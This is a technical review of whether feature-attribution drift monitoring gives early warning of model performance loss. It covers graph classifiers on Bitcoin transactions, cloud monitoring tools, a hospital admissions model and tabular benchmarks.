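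Mougan and colleagues compared NDCG with their classifier on synthetic data in which two features gradually became more correlated. The classifier's AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.52 for NDCG. However, a simple distance between the old and new predictions, which uses no attributions, had a correlation of 0.97 with the shift. The correlation was only 0.18 for a classifier trained on the inputs, but that classifier was apparently also a logistic regression, which can't detect a new correlation between features whose averages stay the same.

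### Drift, a random explainer and a retrained model

All of these statistics assume that the model and the way it is explained stay fixed, and only the cases change. In the literature, "stability" can also mean that an explainer gives the same result when rerun, or that a retrained model relies on the same features as the old one. If either kind of stability is missing, attributions can change in a way that looks like drift.

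Exact Shapley values are slow to compute, so many programs estimate them from random samples, and their answers vary as a result. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes a common method. The program shuffles the features, adds them in that order, records how much the output changes when it adds feature $j$, and averages this change over many shuffles. For a payment with both signs, the estimate for A is the share of shuffles in which A comes before B. With 10 shuffles, its standard deviation is 0.16, not much less than the change of 0.2 that set off the bank's alarm. Averaging over many payments makes this error small.

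Variation from randomly chosen reference data is harder to remove by averaging over cases, because all the cases in a run may share the same reference data. Hwang and colleagues give an example from German Credit, a public lending dataset, in which two runs of the explainer on the same model and applicant produced lists of the top three features with no features in common. Such differences persisted even when the model was confident. An operator can avoid them by keeping the same reference data and random seed, or by using TreeSHAP for tree models, as Zafar and colleagues did.

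Retraining a model can change its attributions even when the data stays the same. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model whose two main features, income and debt-to-income ratio, are strongly correlated. Over 20 rounds of retraining on the same data, income can rank first about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. This instability and the early attribution change in the bank example both depend on features that can substitute for each other. An operator who retrains a model every month therefore needs new reference attributions for each version, or the monitor may raise an alarm even though the data hasn't changed.

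Zafar and colleagues recommend training a simple decision tree to imitate the classifier, training another on the new data, and comparing the features that the two trees use. The top five features or their order changed in all 22 of their tests. In one test, the classifier's AUROC stayed at 87.0%, but the two trees shared only two of their top five features. Small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree, so some of these differences would probably have appeared without drift. Every test included drift, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

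Comparing two models can still be useful for questions about the models themselves. *Delta-Audit* (2025) does this to find how an update, such as fine-tuning, changed the features a model relies on. Mougan and colleagues also compare models to detect concept drift. They trained one model on the outcome $x_1^2x_2$ and another on $x_1x_2^2$, using the same inputs. The inputs, outcomes and predictions had indistinguishable distributions, but the attributions differed. A lender could compare models trained on old and new loans in the same way, but only after the new loans had labels.

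### Detecting a shift is not predicting a loss

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes attribution drift as a possible "early signal" of a loss of accuracy. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) went further in *Explanation Shift*, a workshop paper that was an early version of the work on explanation shift. They wrote that explanation shift can be "a better indicator for the detection of predictive performance changes" than existing methods based on shifts in the data.

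Neither experiment in the workshop paper measured performance. One compared models trained on two different outcomes, which requires new labels. In the other, the outcome was the product of two features, and the researchers raised the correlation between them from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples, the p-values for the change in attributions were below $10^{-147}$. But the outcome was still the product of the two features, so a model that had learned this rule would have lost no accuracy. Each of that model's attributions would also be half of its prediction, so a test on the predictions would have detected the same change.

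By 2025 the claim was weaker. The published paper presents explanation shift as a way to understand how new data affect a model, and Mougan Navarro writes in the thesis that the method is "not able to predict the degradation of prediction performance".

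## A direct test of lead time on changing graphs

Researchers have to time both events in the same stream of data to measure whether attributions change before a model fails. Szandala and Raczkowski did this for graph classifiers. A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a graph of Bitcoin payments, for example, each node can be a transaction and each edge the money passing from one transaction to the next. A graph classifier assigns a class to a whole graph, or to one node based on the nodes around it.

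### Edge masks and prediction sets

On a graph, attributions can describe edges instead of input features. An edge mask gives each edge a number from 0 to 1 for its importance to the prediction. Some explainers learn a mask for a given graph by gradient descent, as *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes. Szandala and Raczkowski based theirs on PGExplainer, a method from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020). It trains a second network once to find the edges that matter to the classifier, then applies that network to new graphs. The mask at step $t$ is

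$$M_t=\sigma(\ell_t)\odot A_t,$$

where $\sigma(\ell_t)$ is the learned importance of each possible edge and $A_t$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't.

The main measure of harm is loss of coverage, which occurs when too few sets of candidate classes contain the true class. A conformal predictor builds these sets from the classifier's probabilities. Suppose a bank has 99 labelled payments and wants 90% coverage. For each payment, it subtracts the probability the classifier gave to the true class from one, then uses the 90th smallest result as the threshold $\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.7, the set for a new payment includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.6 gets both "fraud" and "genuine", while one with a fraud probability of 0.9 gets only "fraud".

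*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves that this procedure reaches the target on average if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Data that change over time break this condition, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that dependence between time steps also breaks it on evolving graphs. High coverage isn't always useful, because a predictor can reach it by returning every class, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out.

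Coverage was a strict measure in the main experiments. The median $\hat q$ was 0.018, so a class entered the prediction set only if its probability was at least 98.2%. If the classifier gave the true class a probability of 97%, its prediction was correct but still counted as a coverage failure. The lead times in these experiments are therefore measured relative to a loss of confidence in the true class.

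### Two corrections to the drift statistic

Szandala and Raczkowski measure attribution drift on a graph by averaging each edge's mask value over a batch, dividing by the share of graphs that contain the edge, and tracking how much the result falls for the most important edges. The division keeps an edge from seeming less important just because fewer graphs contain it. Suppose an edge has a mask value of 0.8 wherever it appears, and it goes from appearing in every graph to appearing in only half of them. The classifier relies on it as much as before where it exists, but its average falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while dividing by the share gives 0.8 both times.

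They tested this correction with a decoy, a cluster of edges that thinned out on the same schedule as a predictive cluster but had no connection to the label. When the alarm went off, they ranked the edges by how much importance each had lost. With the correction, 62% of the top-ranked edges were predictive, whereas all of them came from the decoy without it.

The other correction deals with node numbers. A computer stores an edge as a pair of numbers, such as "node 3 to node 8", but node 3 in one graph may have nothing to do with node 3 in the next. When Szandala and Raczkowski renumbered the nodes and changed nothing else, the uncorrected statistic changed by 0.69, on a scale where 1 means the important edges have lost all their mask value. They therefore grouped edges by structural role. A node's degree is its number of edges, and an edge's role is the pair of degree ranges of its two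 nodes. Four ranges give ten possible roles. Renumbering doesn't affect these roles, so the new statistic stayed the same.

The main monitor, which they call the mass channel, combines the two ideas:

$$D=1-\frac{\sum_\rho m_t(\rho)/\varphi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho)}{\sum_\rho m_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho)/\varphi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho)}$$

Here $m_t(\rho)$ is the total mask value per graph on edges with role $\rho$, $\varphi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho)$ is the number of such edges per graph in the reference period, and the sums cover the six most important roles.

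Because the formula divides by the old number of edges instead of the current one, it largely undoes the first correction. If half the edges in every role disappear and the rest keep their mask values, $D$ rises to 0.5. Szandala and Raczkowski chose the old number because the current one would cancel out the loss they wanted to detect. When they divided by the current number instead, the median lead under node removal fell from 13 steps to 6.5, so about half of that lead came from counting lost edges as lost reliance. The decoy test used the version that divides by the current number, so it doesn't show that the mass channel would ignore a disappearing decoy.

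### Six kinds of change and a control

The synthetic graphs had 25 nodes and arrived in batches of 64, one batch per step. Every positive graph contained a dense cluster of edges, B, and 65% also contained a second cluster, A, so the classifier could recognize most positive graphs from either cluster. In the gradual regimes, A declined first and B followed after a pause.

Szandala and Raczkowski registered a prediction for each of six regimes before running them. They also added a control in which edges became denser throughout the graph. They ran each condition 30 times. A Page–Hinkley detector, which adds up deviations from the reference level, raised an alarm when the total passed a threshold. The table gives the alarms' median lead over the loss of coverage, measured in steps.

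| Change | Prediction | Mass channel | Runs with a positive lead | Either channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: A's nodes disappear | Lead | +13 | 28 of 30 | +13 |
| Thinning: A's edges become rarer | Lead | +9 | 21 of 30 | +14.5 |
| Mixed: removal plus irrelevant new edges | Lead | +8 | 21 of 30 | +8 |
| Rewiring: A's edges run through new nodes | Lead | −14 | 2 of 30 | +8.5 |
| Sudden collapse of A and B | No lead | −1 | 1 of 30 | 0 |
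| Harmless: irrelevant new edges only | No alarm | No alarms | | 1 alarm in 10 test runs |
| Control: denser edges everywhere | Harm without an alarm | No alarms | | 29 alarms in 30 runs |

Five of the six predictions held for the mass channel, but the lead times varied widely. In a quarter of the thinning runs, the alarm came at least three steps after coverage had failed.

The sudden collapse tests whether the mass channel is simply a faster detector than coverage, since a faster detector would also have been early there. The harmless regime is a weaker test because it only adds edges, and the mass channel responds only to losses. A harmless loss of edges would have been a harder test, but no condition included one.

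In the control, coverage failed in all 30 runs, but the mass channel never raised an alarm. The added edges made positive graphs harder to recognize but left both clusters in place. The channel's correlation with the coverage shortfall was −0.88, which is the wrong direction for a warning, since it generally measured more mask value on the important roles as coverage got worse.

### A second channel for rewiring

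Under rewiring, the mass channel's alarm came a median of 14 steps late. The new edges connected nodes with similar degrees to the old ones, so they fell into the same roles and replaced the lost mask value. Using coarser or finer roles didn't help; the leads were −14 and −18 steps, respectively.

Szandala and Raczkowski then added a distributional channel. It divides each role's importance by the total over all roles, which gives a set of shares $p(\rho)$, and compares these with the reference shares:

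$$D_{\mathrm{dist}}=\frac12\sum_\rho\bigl|p_t(\rho)-p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho)\bigr|$$

This can detect a shift of importance between roles even if the total stays the same. An alarm from either channel now came before the loss of coverage in all four gradual regimes, with median leads of 8 to 14.5 steps. The paper's abstract reports this range, which includes rewiring, a regime where the original method failed. The researchers designed the second channel after seeing that failure, so the rewiring result doesn't confirm their prediction.

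The second channel also makes an alarm less specific. Its threshold was set on 20 harmless runs, and it raised one false alarm across ten others. It also went off in 29 of the 30 control runs. Those alarms were correct in that coverage had failed, but an operator could no longer take an alarm as a sign that the classifier had switched from one cluster to another.

### Did the lead depend on a fallback?

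Szandala and Raczkowski checked each of the 30 models for a fallback by deleting cluster A from the old graphs. Eighteen stayed above the preset threshold of 96% accuracy. Their median lead was 29 steps under removal, 20.5 under thinning and 14 in the mixed regime. For the other 12 models, the median lead across these three regimes was −3.5 steps, and fewer than half of the runs had a positive lead.

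Szandala and Raczkowski conclude that there is no lead without a fallback, but the removal results don't fit this well. Under removal, 28 of the 30 models gave a positive lead, including all 18 with a fallback, so 10 of the 12 without one must have too. A likely reason is that the mass channel falls when edges disappear, whether or not the classifier has switched to anything else. A fallback still made the leads longer.

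Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found a related pattern in tabular data. Eight supply-chain models experienced the same shift during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their coverage losses ranged from negligible to catastrophic. Across 16 tasks, models whose feature importance was concentrated in one feature tended to lose more coverage. Ordinary shift detectors reacted to all the tasks alike. The pattern held only partly on nine other datasets, and it didn't identify neural network failures. Szandala and Raczkowski used neural networks.

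Even with a fallback, the lead can't be longer than the interval between the start of the drift and the loss of coverage. Over the 150 harmful runs, the combined monitor's leads had a rank correlation of 0.79 with this interval. Part of that correlation is expected, because the lead equals the interval minus the delay before the alarm. If the delay were the same in every run, the correlation would be perfect. The experimenters also set the schedule, with 36 steps between the start of A's decline and the start of B's, so the leads are weak evidence of how much warning a real change would allow.

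The results were similar on larger graphs of 50 to 100 nodes, where the median lead under removal was 15.5 to 20.5 steps and the mass channel was still late under rewiring. The kind of attribution mattered more than graph size. In a separate test with ten runs, masks gave a median lead of 24.5 steps and a gradient-based attribution gave 22. A score based on whether deleting an edge would flip the prediction was seven steps late and never early, because it changes only when predictions are about to change.

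### Simpler monitors on the same graphs

A monitor can also track the graph itself. Szandala and Raczkowski compared their channels with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions, applied to node degrees and to the classifier's internal representations of the graphs. They gave each monitor the lowest threshold that produced no false alarms in the 30 harmless runs. The lead times are medians over all 150 harmful runs, including those with a sudden collapse.

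| Monitor | Lead, in steps | Control runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mass channel | +3 | 0% |
| Distributional channel | −0.5 | 93% |
| Either channel | +5 | 93% |
| MMD of node degrees | +8 | 100% |
| MMD of internal representations | 0 | 97% |
| Edge masks with the first correction only | +10.5 | 0% |

The degree monitor, which counts each node's edges, gave more warning than the mass channel and detected harm that the mass channel missed. The difference in warning time depends on the mix of regimes. Under thinning, the mass channel gave 14 steps of warning and the degree monitor gave 9. Under rewiring, the mass channel was 10 steps late and the degree monitor was 22 steps early. The degree monitor needed a much higher threshold, however, because at the study's default setting it raised a false alarm in 87% of the harmless runs.

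Szandala and Raczkowski argue that the attribution channel has a different advantage, because its alarm points to a change in what the classifier relies on and not just in the graph. This argument is more convincing for the last monitor in the table, which divides by the current presence of each edge. That monitor also had the longest lead, but it works only if node numbers keep their meaning, as they did in the synthetic graphs and did not in the Bitcoin data. Columns in tabular data usually keep their meaning, so this monitor is probably the better guide to what attributions could do there.

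Predictive uncertainty, the average entropy of the classifier's probabilities, gave no lead time at any threshold. With $\hat q$ at 0.018, coverage fails as soon as confidence drops slightly, so uncertainty has almost no time to change first. It might have been a better early warning of accuracy loss.

### Injected drift in Bitcoin transactions

Szandala and Raczkowski ran a test on real data using the Elliptic dataset, which Weber, Weidele and colleagues released in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019). It contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps about two weeks apart, with 4,545 transactions labeled "illicit" and 42,019 labeled "licit". The classifier classified each transaction using a small graph of its neighbors, up to two payments away.

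One experiment mixed real transactions into a stream with no trend and then added drift in two stages. The first stage gradually removed the most connected neighbor from each small graph. The second, later stage copied the features of licit transactions into illicit ones, to simulate criminals imitating normal customers. The mass channel raised an alarm in all 15 runs. The harm detector went off in 14 of them, and the mass channel's median lead was 27 steps. In 15 other runs without drift, the mass channel raised no false alarms.

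This test defined harm as a loss of accuracy on batches with equal numbers of licit and illicit transactions, so it tests accuracy more directly than the synthetic tests do. The original plan was to use coverage of the illicit class, but that class's threshold was at least 0.99 in 14 of the 15 runs. The prediction sets then nearly always included "illicit", so coverage stayed high regardless of how the classifier performed.

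The 27-step lead time depends on the design of the experiment. The alarm responded to the first change, the removal of a well-connected neighbor. The accuracy loss came from the second, in which criminals imitate licit customers. The first change doesn't cause the second; the experimenters had scheduled the second for later. If they had stopped after the first stage and accuracy had held, the same alarm would have been a false one. The runs without drift test only whether random variation sets off the alarm, not whether a harmless change does.

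The simpler monitors did about as well. The degree monitor had a lead time of 32 steps and two false alarms in 15 runs, and the MMD of internal representations had a lead time of 30 steps and three false alarms. With so few runs, a monitor with no false alarms could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 18%, so the difference in false alarms may be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much the edges matter on this dataset. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) trained one type of graph classifier on the real edges and on randomly shuffled ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.29 with the real edges and 0.38 with the shuffled ones. The same type of model reached 0.69 when Maganti kept the test period's graph out of training, so the comparison comes from a setup in which the model did poorly. Still, if a classifier would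 do as well without the real edges, changes in edge attributions may be a poor indicator of its accuracy.

### The market shutdown

The Elliptic data also contain a real disruption, the closure of a dark market at step 43. Weber and colleagues found that every method they tested did poorly afterwards, even a random forest retrained after each step. Maganti reports that labelled illicit transactions fell from 116 in step 42 to 18 in step 43.

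Szandala and Raczkowski trained their classifier on steps 1 to 12, used steps 13 to 25 as the reference and started monitoring at step 26. Neither role channel raised an alarm in any of the 15 runs, and neither did a monitor of the share of transactions the classifier labeled as illicit. They describe the shutdown as a real-world version of the sudden collapse, which left no time for a warning.

Overall coverage would have hidden the failure. With a single threshold for both classes, it rose from 90.1% in the reference period to 93.2% after the shutdown, while coverage of the illicit class fell from 68.1% to 8.3%. Part of the rise must have come from illicit cases becoming rarer, because overall coverage could not have exceeded 90.8% if they had still made up a tenth of the total. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a separate guarantee for each class would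 hold under any label shift, but useful prediction sets then require many labelled cases of every class. Other kinds of shift are harder to handle. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that without an assumption about the shift, unlabelled data can't determine the threshold each class needs.

The shutdown doesn't look like pure label shift, although Maganti describes it that way. Under label shift, a fixed model's recall stays the same, but in Maganti's results it fell from 36% in step 42 to 6% in step 43. It was still 4% in step 49, when illicit transactions were back up to 11.8% of the labelled cases. The illicit transactions themselves must have changed, as Szandala and Raczkowski also think. Maganti found that the overall distribution of inputs barely changed, which is possible because so few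 transactions were illicit.

Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, reconstructed most of the dataset's features and found that many summarize the history of the Bitcoin addresses involved up to a date after the last test step. A live monitor could not have computed these features, which is a further problem for any test of early warning on this dataset. For a related dataset of addresses, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, rebuilt the features from past information only and also split the data by time. With both changes, a random forest's F1 score fell from 0.846 to 0.291.

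Some of the natural harm in the data seems to have been gradual, although Szandala and Raczkowski write that it was all abrupt and that early warning of naturally occurring gradual harm therefore remains untested. With a separate threshold for each class, coverage of illicit transactions collapsed in 14 of their 15 runs, a median of three steps, or about six weeks, before the market shut down. The recall of Maganti's model also fell before the shutdown, from 83% in step 35 to 58% in step 38 and 36% in step 42. The attribution channels gave no warning of this earlier decline either.

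## Attribution monitoring on tabular data and in production

In October 2019, Claudiu Gruia, a Google software engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of people a day, received an automatic alert about one of them. An input feature, which *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) calls F1, had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply. Gruia quickly retrained the model, two other features took over F1's role, and accuracy recovered. The cause was an infrastructure migration that had left F1 missing from many examples.

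The alert exposed a real fault in a very large service, and the team fixed it. But Taly and Sato don't say when the alert went off or when accuracy fell, so their account isn't evidence that the alert gave any lead time. There was probably little lead time, because the other two features made up for the loss of F1 only after Gruia retrained the model. The deployed version apparently had no fallback, so its accuracy would have started to fall as soon as F1 went missing.

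Taly and Sato also don't say how many other alerts the team received, or how many of those were false alarms. Their account was part of an announcement of attribution monitoring as a new feature for Google's cloud customers, and a product announcement is unlikely to include those figures.

A much simpler check might have caught the fault just as soon. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* gives the example of a lender whose loan-approval model learned from applications that always stated the applicant's age. The lender later made age optional, and a check for missing values raised an alert. That check doesn't use attributions, and it would have detected the gaps in F1 too. Attributions also indicate whether the model needs the missing feature. This could save a lot of work in a service with hundreds of features, where some are always going missing, but Taly and Sato don't compare the two kinds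 of alert.

### How the cloud tools measure attribution drift

Google's tool, part of its Vertex AI platform, averages the absolute attributions of each feature and compares the result with a reference value:

$$d_j=\Bigl|\operatorname{mean}_{\text{new}}|\phi_j|-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{ref}}|\phi_j|\Bigr|$$

Drift is in the same units as the model's score. If a feature used to move a fraud probability by 12 percentage points on average and now moves it by 4, its drift is 8 points. Because the formula ignores signs, a feature that used to raise every score by 5 points and now lowers every score by 5 has a drift of zero.

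Current attributions can be compared with those from the training data or from an earlier period in production. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* calls the first comparison skew and the second drift, and recommends drift monitoring when the training data are not available. The choice matters for early warning because attributions can stop changing before accuracy falls, as they did for the bank whose classifier fell back on a second sign of fraud.

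Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives a default threshold of 0.3 for the distance between two distributions of an input feature, not for attributions. The example code in Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* sets the attribution threshold to 0.0003. If the tool still uses the 2021 formula and the score is a probability, an alert would go off when a feature's average contribution changed by 0.03 percentage points. The example is a small model that identifies flower species, so operators shouldn't treat the number as a recommendation.

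Amazon's tool instead compares feature rankings using NDCG, and raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a hypothetical college admissions model. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. This reversal of the ranking gives an NDCG of 0.69, which triggers an alert.

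NDCG uses only the order of the new attributions, not their sizes, so it is insensitive to some large changes. Suppose only the SAT score loses importance, and the other two attributions stay at 0.50 and 0.05.

| New attribution of SAT score | New position | NDCG | Amazon alert | Drift by Google's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | First | 1 | No | 0.19 |
| 0.06 | Second | 0.93 | No | 0.64 |
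| 0.04 | Third | 0.85 | Yes | 0.66 |

The model's most important feature could lose more than 90% of its attribution without triggering an alert. Amazon's tool would therefore have detected Google's fault only if F1 had fallen below enough other features when ranked by attribution.

No published test shows how well either tool predicts a loss of accuracy. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* evaluates bias alerts, the computing resources used to collect data, and the benefit of retraining only when errors rise. It does not evaluate attribution alerts. In its example of a lasting change in the world, falling interest rates made a loan model reject too many applicants, and the alert came from comparing the model's predictions with labels.

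Taly and Sato themselves give an example in which attribution monitoring would not detect a complete failure. The correct label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and the model simply returns the first input. In the training data the second input is always 0, so the model is always right. In production the second input is always 1, so the model is always wrong. The first input is still 1 half the time, so the model's scores, attributions and confidence look the same as before. Monitoring the second input would reveal the change, but its attribution is zero, so an operator who monitors only the features with high attributions, as Google Cloud advises, would miss it.

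Both companies are now withdrawing from this business to some degree. Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, did the same that day with Clarify, the service that computes the attributions. Existing customers can continue to use both, but Amazon plans no new features and advises customers to run the open-source SHAP library themselves. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* also recommends several open-source monitoring pipelines. One of them includes a check on the data, not on attributions, that by default raises an alert when more than 30% of the input features drift.

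Google Cloud's attribution monitoring depends on Vertex Explainable AI, which Google deprecated on 16 March 2026 and will shut down a year later. Neither company has said that attribution alerts performed badly, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about whether the method works.

### An emergency department during COVID-19

A better-documented case comes from Southampton General Hospital. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues studied 82,402 visits to its emergency department between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained an XGBoost model on about half of these visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They tested it on 37,367 visits from before the first British lockdown began on 23 March 2020, and on 4,726 visits from after that date.

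The researchers tracked each feature's share of the total attribution, $|\phi_j|/\sum_k|\phi_k|$, averaged over each week's patients. Using shares removes the effect of the rising admission rate, which made all the attributions larger. But when one feature's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, even if the model uses them as before.

Three features gained importance around the lockdown: respiration rate, the way the patient arrived, and a field in which triage nurses record details of the complaint. The general complaint fields and the number of existing conditions lost importance. AUROC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it. It had not fallen significantly in the first weeks of March, although the patients and the department's procedures had already changed. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that changes in attributions could therefore prompt retraining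 before performance gets significantly worse.

They did not test this with an alarm threshold, so there is no lead time to report. AUROC did not fall significantly in early March, but that is weak evidence that the model was still working as well as before. Scaling the study's confidence intervals to a single week gives a margin of error of roughly 0.02 before the lockdown and 0.03 during it. The whole drop was only 0.03, so much of it could have happened in March without being detectable.

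The hospital had too few patients each week to measure a small change in AUROC. Label delay was not the problem, since a hospital knows within hours or days whether it has admitted a patient. Attributions might help when samples are this small, because they can show a clear shift in a few hundred cases when AUROC can't, but the study doesn't compare how quickly each would have set off an alarm.

Respiration rate had also gained importance in December 2019, probably because of flu, and AUROC stayed stable until the pandemic. An alarm in December would have been a false warning about the model, but Duckworth and colleagues point out that it could still have been useful to the hospital as a sign of respiratory illness in the area.

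Simple counts would have shown much of the same change. Staff began recording vital signs for a much larger share of patients, which the researchers give as one explanation for the greater importance of respiration rate. Fewer people walked in on their own, which explains the change in arrival mode. As with Google's F1, part of the signal came from how often a value was present.

Duckworth and colleagues also propose, as a diagnostic rule, that if performance gets worse while attributions stay the same, the relation between inputs and outcomes must have changed. In Taly and Sato's two-input example, however, the relation stays the same, and the model fails because an input it ignores has changed.

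*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) still describes the effect of drift on such models as little explored in emergency medicine.

### Twenty-two tests with drift and none without

Zafar and colleagues studied attributions under drift more systematically with FMMO, a framework that combines four checks. It compares the top features according to TreeSHAP, compares the top features of simple decision trees trained to imitate the classifier, tests whether another classifier can tell new inputs from old ones, and estimates performance from confidence with CBPE. It calls for an audit if any check finds a change.

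They trained random forests and XGBoost models on five datasets: criminal records from COMPAS, German Credit, crime rates in American communities, the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, and a synthetic dataset. The datasets range from 1,000 to 25,000 cases. They then distorted the test data, either by adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 or by applying what they call uniform noise, which multiplies each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and then shifts it. They tuned the size of the shift so that performance would fall substantially. They also tested natural drift by training on expenditure survey data from 2017 to 2019 and testing on data from 2020.

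Zafar and colleagues' results are more favorable to TreeSHAP than their conclusion, which is that it can look misleadingly stable while a model gets worse. The table sorts their 22 tests by how much AUROC fell and counts a change in attribution whenever the top five features or their order differed.

| | Tests | TreeSHAP top five changed | FMMO alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by two points or more | 11 | 9 | 11 |
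| AUROC fell by less than two points | 11 | 4 | 11 |

The TreeSHAP ranking stayed the same in nine tests, and in seven of them the model had lost little or no accuracy. For an operator monitoring accuracy, an unchanged ranking was the right result in those seven. Zafar and colleagues count it as a failure because they wanted TreeSHAP to detect any change in the inputs.

However, the pattern is not very firm. With a limit of three points instead of two, the ranking changed in six of the eight harmful tests and seven of the other 14. One of the changes also depends on an impossible entry in the published results, in which both lists contain the same five features and exactly one is out of place.

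The two misses were serious. With uniform noise on the expenditure data, XGBoost's AUROC fell from 85.4% to 79.5%, but its top five features kept their order. The random forest lost ten points on synthetic data with Gaussian noise, yet even its top ten features included only one new one. A monitor that used the sizes of the attributions might have done better in both cases.

The natural drift of 2020 affected the two models differently. The random forest lost 1.4 points of AUROC, and its top five features stayed the same. XGBoost lost 2.7 points, and only two of its top five positions held the same feature as before. The data were the same for both models, so an operator can't assume that an alarm threshold chosen for one model will suit another.

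The full framework raised an alarm in all 22 tests. In one, the random forest's AUROC on the expenditure data fell from 87.00% to 86.99%, and in another, on German Credit, AUROC stayed at 75.70%. These are false alarms if the aim is to predict a loss of performance. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the risk of false alarms would require tests without drift, which they did not run.

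Raising an alert when any one of several checks finds a change makes false alarms more likely. If each of the four checks raised a false alarm in 5% of quiet periods, independently of the others, the combination would raise one in 19% of them. The rule also discards useful information. CBPE correctly raised no alert on the expenditure data, where the forest's AUROC barely moved, but did raise one on the community crime data with uniform noise, where the forest lost nine points. The combined rule still raised an alert on the expenditure data because of the other checks.

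### More false positives for one group

Zafar and colleagues also studied a different kind of harm. They distorted age and race in the COMPAS data and measured how often the random forest wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend, separately for a protected group and a privileged one.

| | False positive rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 37.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
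| Privileged group | 10.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Accuracy fell much less than false positives rose because the model now predicted reoffending far more often, and so missed fewer people who did reoffend. If half of the protected group reoffended, the share of those reoffenders the model missed must have fallen by about 24 percentage points. Zafar and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, but at about four points in each group, it would have counted as harm for the lender with a three-point limit.

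Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the change, so a monitor limited to the top five could not detect a shift in it. This is partly a limitation of using a short list. Age's attribution may well have changed, but the researchers don't report it.

Under a milder distortion, the protected group's false positive rate rose from 37.8% to 44.5%, while its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A check on the age distribution alone missed this too. Even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy would have given little cause for concern. An operator needs labels for each group to detect this kind of harm.

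### Relying on one feature

Attributions can also help show where a model is vulnerable before it is deployed. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this on a classifier that predicts an outcome called "treatment". The study used a causal model of the data to weaken the link between the outcome and each of the classifier's five most important features, one at a time. The classifier failed for only one of these links and withstood even the largest simulated change to each of the other four.

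The study presents this as evidence that SHAP can't show which changes are dangerous. But the feature that broke the classifier had the highest average attribution, 2.06, compared with 0.34 for the second. The size of that gap singled out the feature, which the ranking alone would not have done.

Monitoring attributions after deployment would probably have missed this failure, because a weaker link between a feature and the outcome is a form of concept drift.

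Lee uses a similar idea to predict which models will lose coverage. The measure is the top feature's share of the total average absolute attribution:

$$C=\frac{\phi_1}{\sum_j\phi_j}$$

Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, used data from February to July 2020 to set the thresholds for 90% coverage and to compute $C$, and tested on later data.

| Task | Top feature's share | Number of classes | Fall in coverage, in points |
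|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 137 | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 50.7% | 45 | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 69 | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 459 | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 25 | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, by item | 28.9% | 13 | 11.3 |
| Plant | 23.9% | 35 | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, by order | 23.7% | 13 | 8.5 |

The rank correlation between the top feature's share and the fall in coverage is 0.83. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 1.00, so the true relation could be quite weak. Lee describes this result as exploratory. The sales office model lost almost no coverage even though one feature accounted for 43% of its attributions, so a high share need not lead to harm.

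The number of classes could explain much of the pattern. It has a correlation of 0.74 with the fall in coverage, and when Lee adjusted the number of classes and concentration for each other, neither was significant. Lee tried four other measures of concentration on the same eight tasks, and none had a significant correlation. Choosing the best of five measures makes its result look stronger than it is.

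Lee then added eight datasets from other fields. The correlation across all 16 was 0.85, and the number of classes no longer mattered. But four of the new datasets had no real shift between training and test data. Their models relied little on any one feature and kept their coverage, which raises the correlation, but without a shift they would probably have kept it even if they had relied heavily on one feature. The correlation also depended on the type of model. On the original eight tasks, it was 0.83 for LightGBM (the boosted-tree model Lee mainly used), 0.55 for XGBoost and 0.30 for random forests.

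Lee measured coverage, not accuracy, but the three worst models lost more than 70 points of coverage and had almost certainly deteriorated badly. Their predictions became more confident as they failed, so an operator who estimated accuracy from confidence would have seen the estimate rise.

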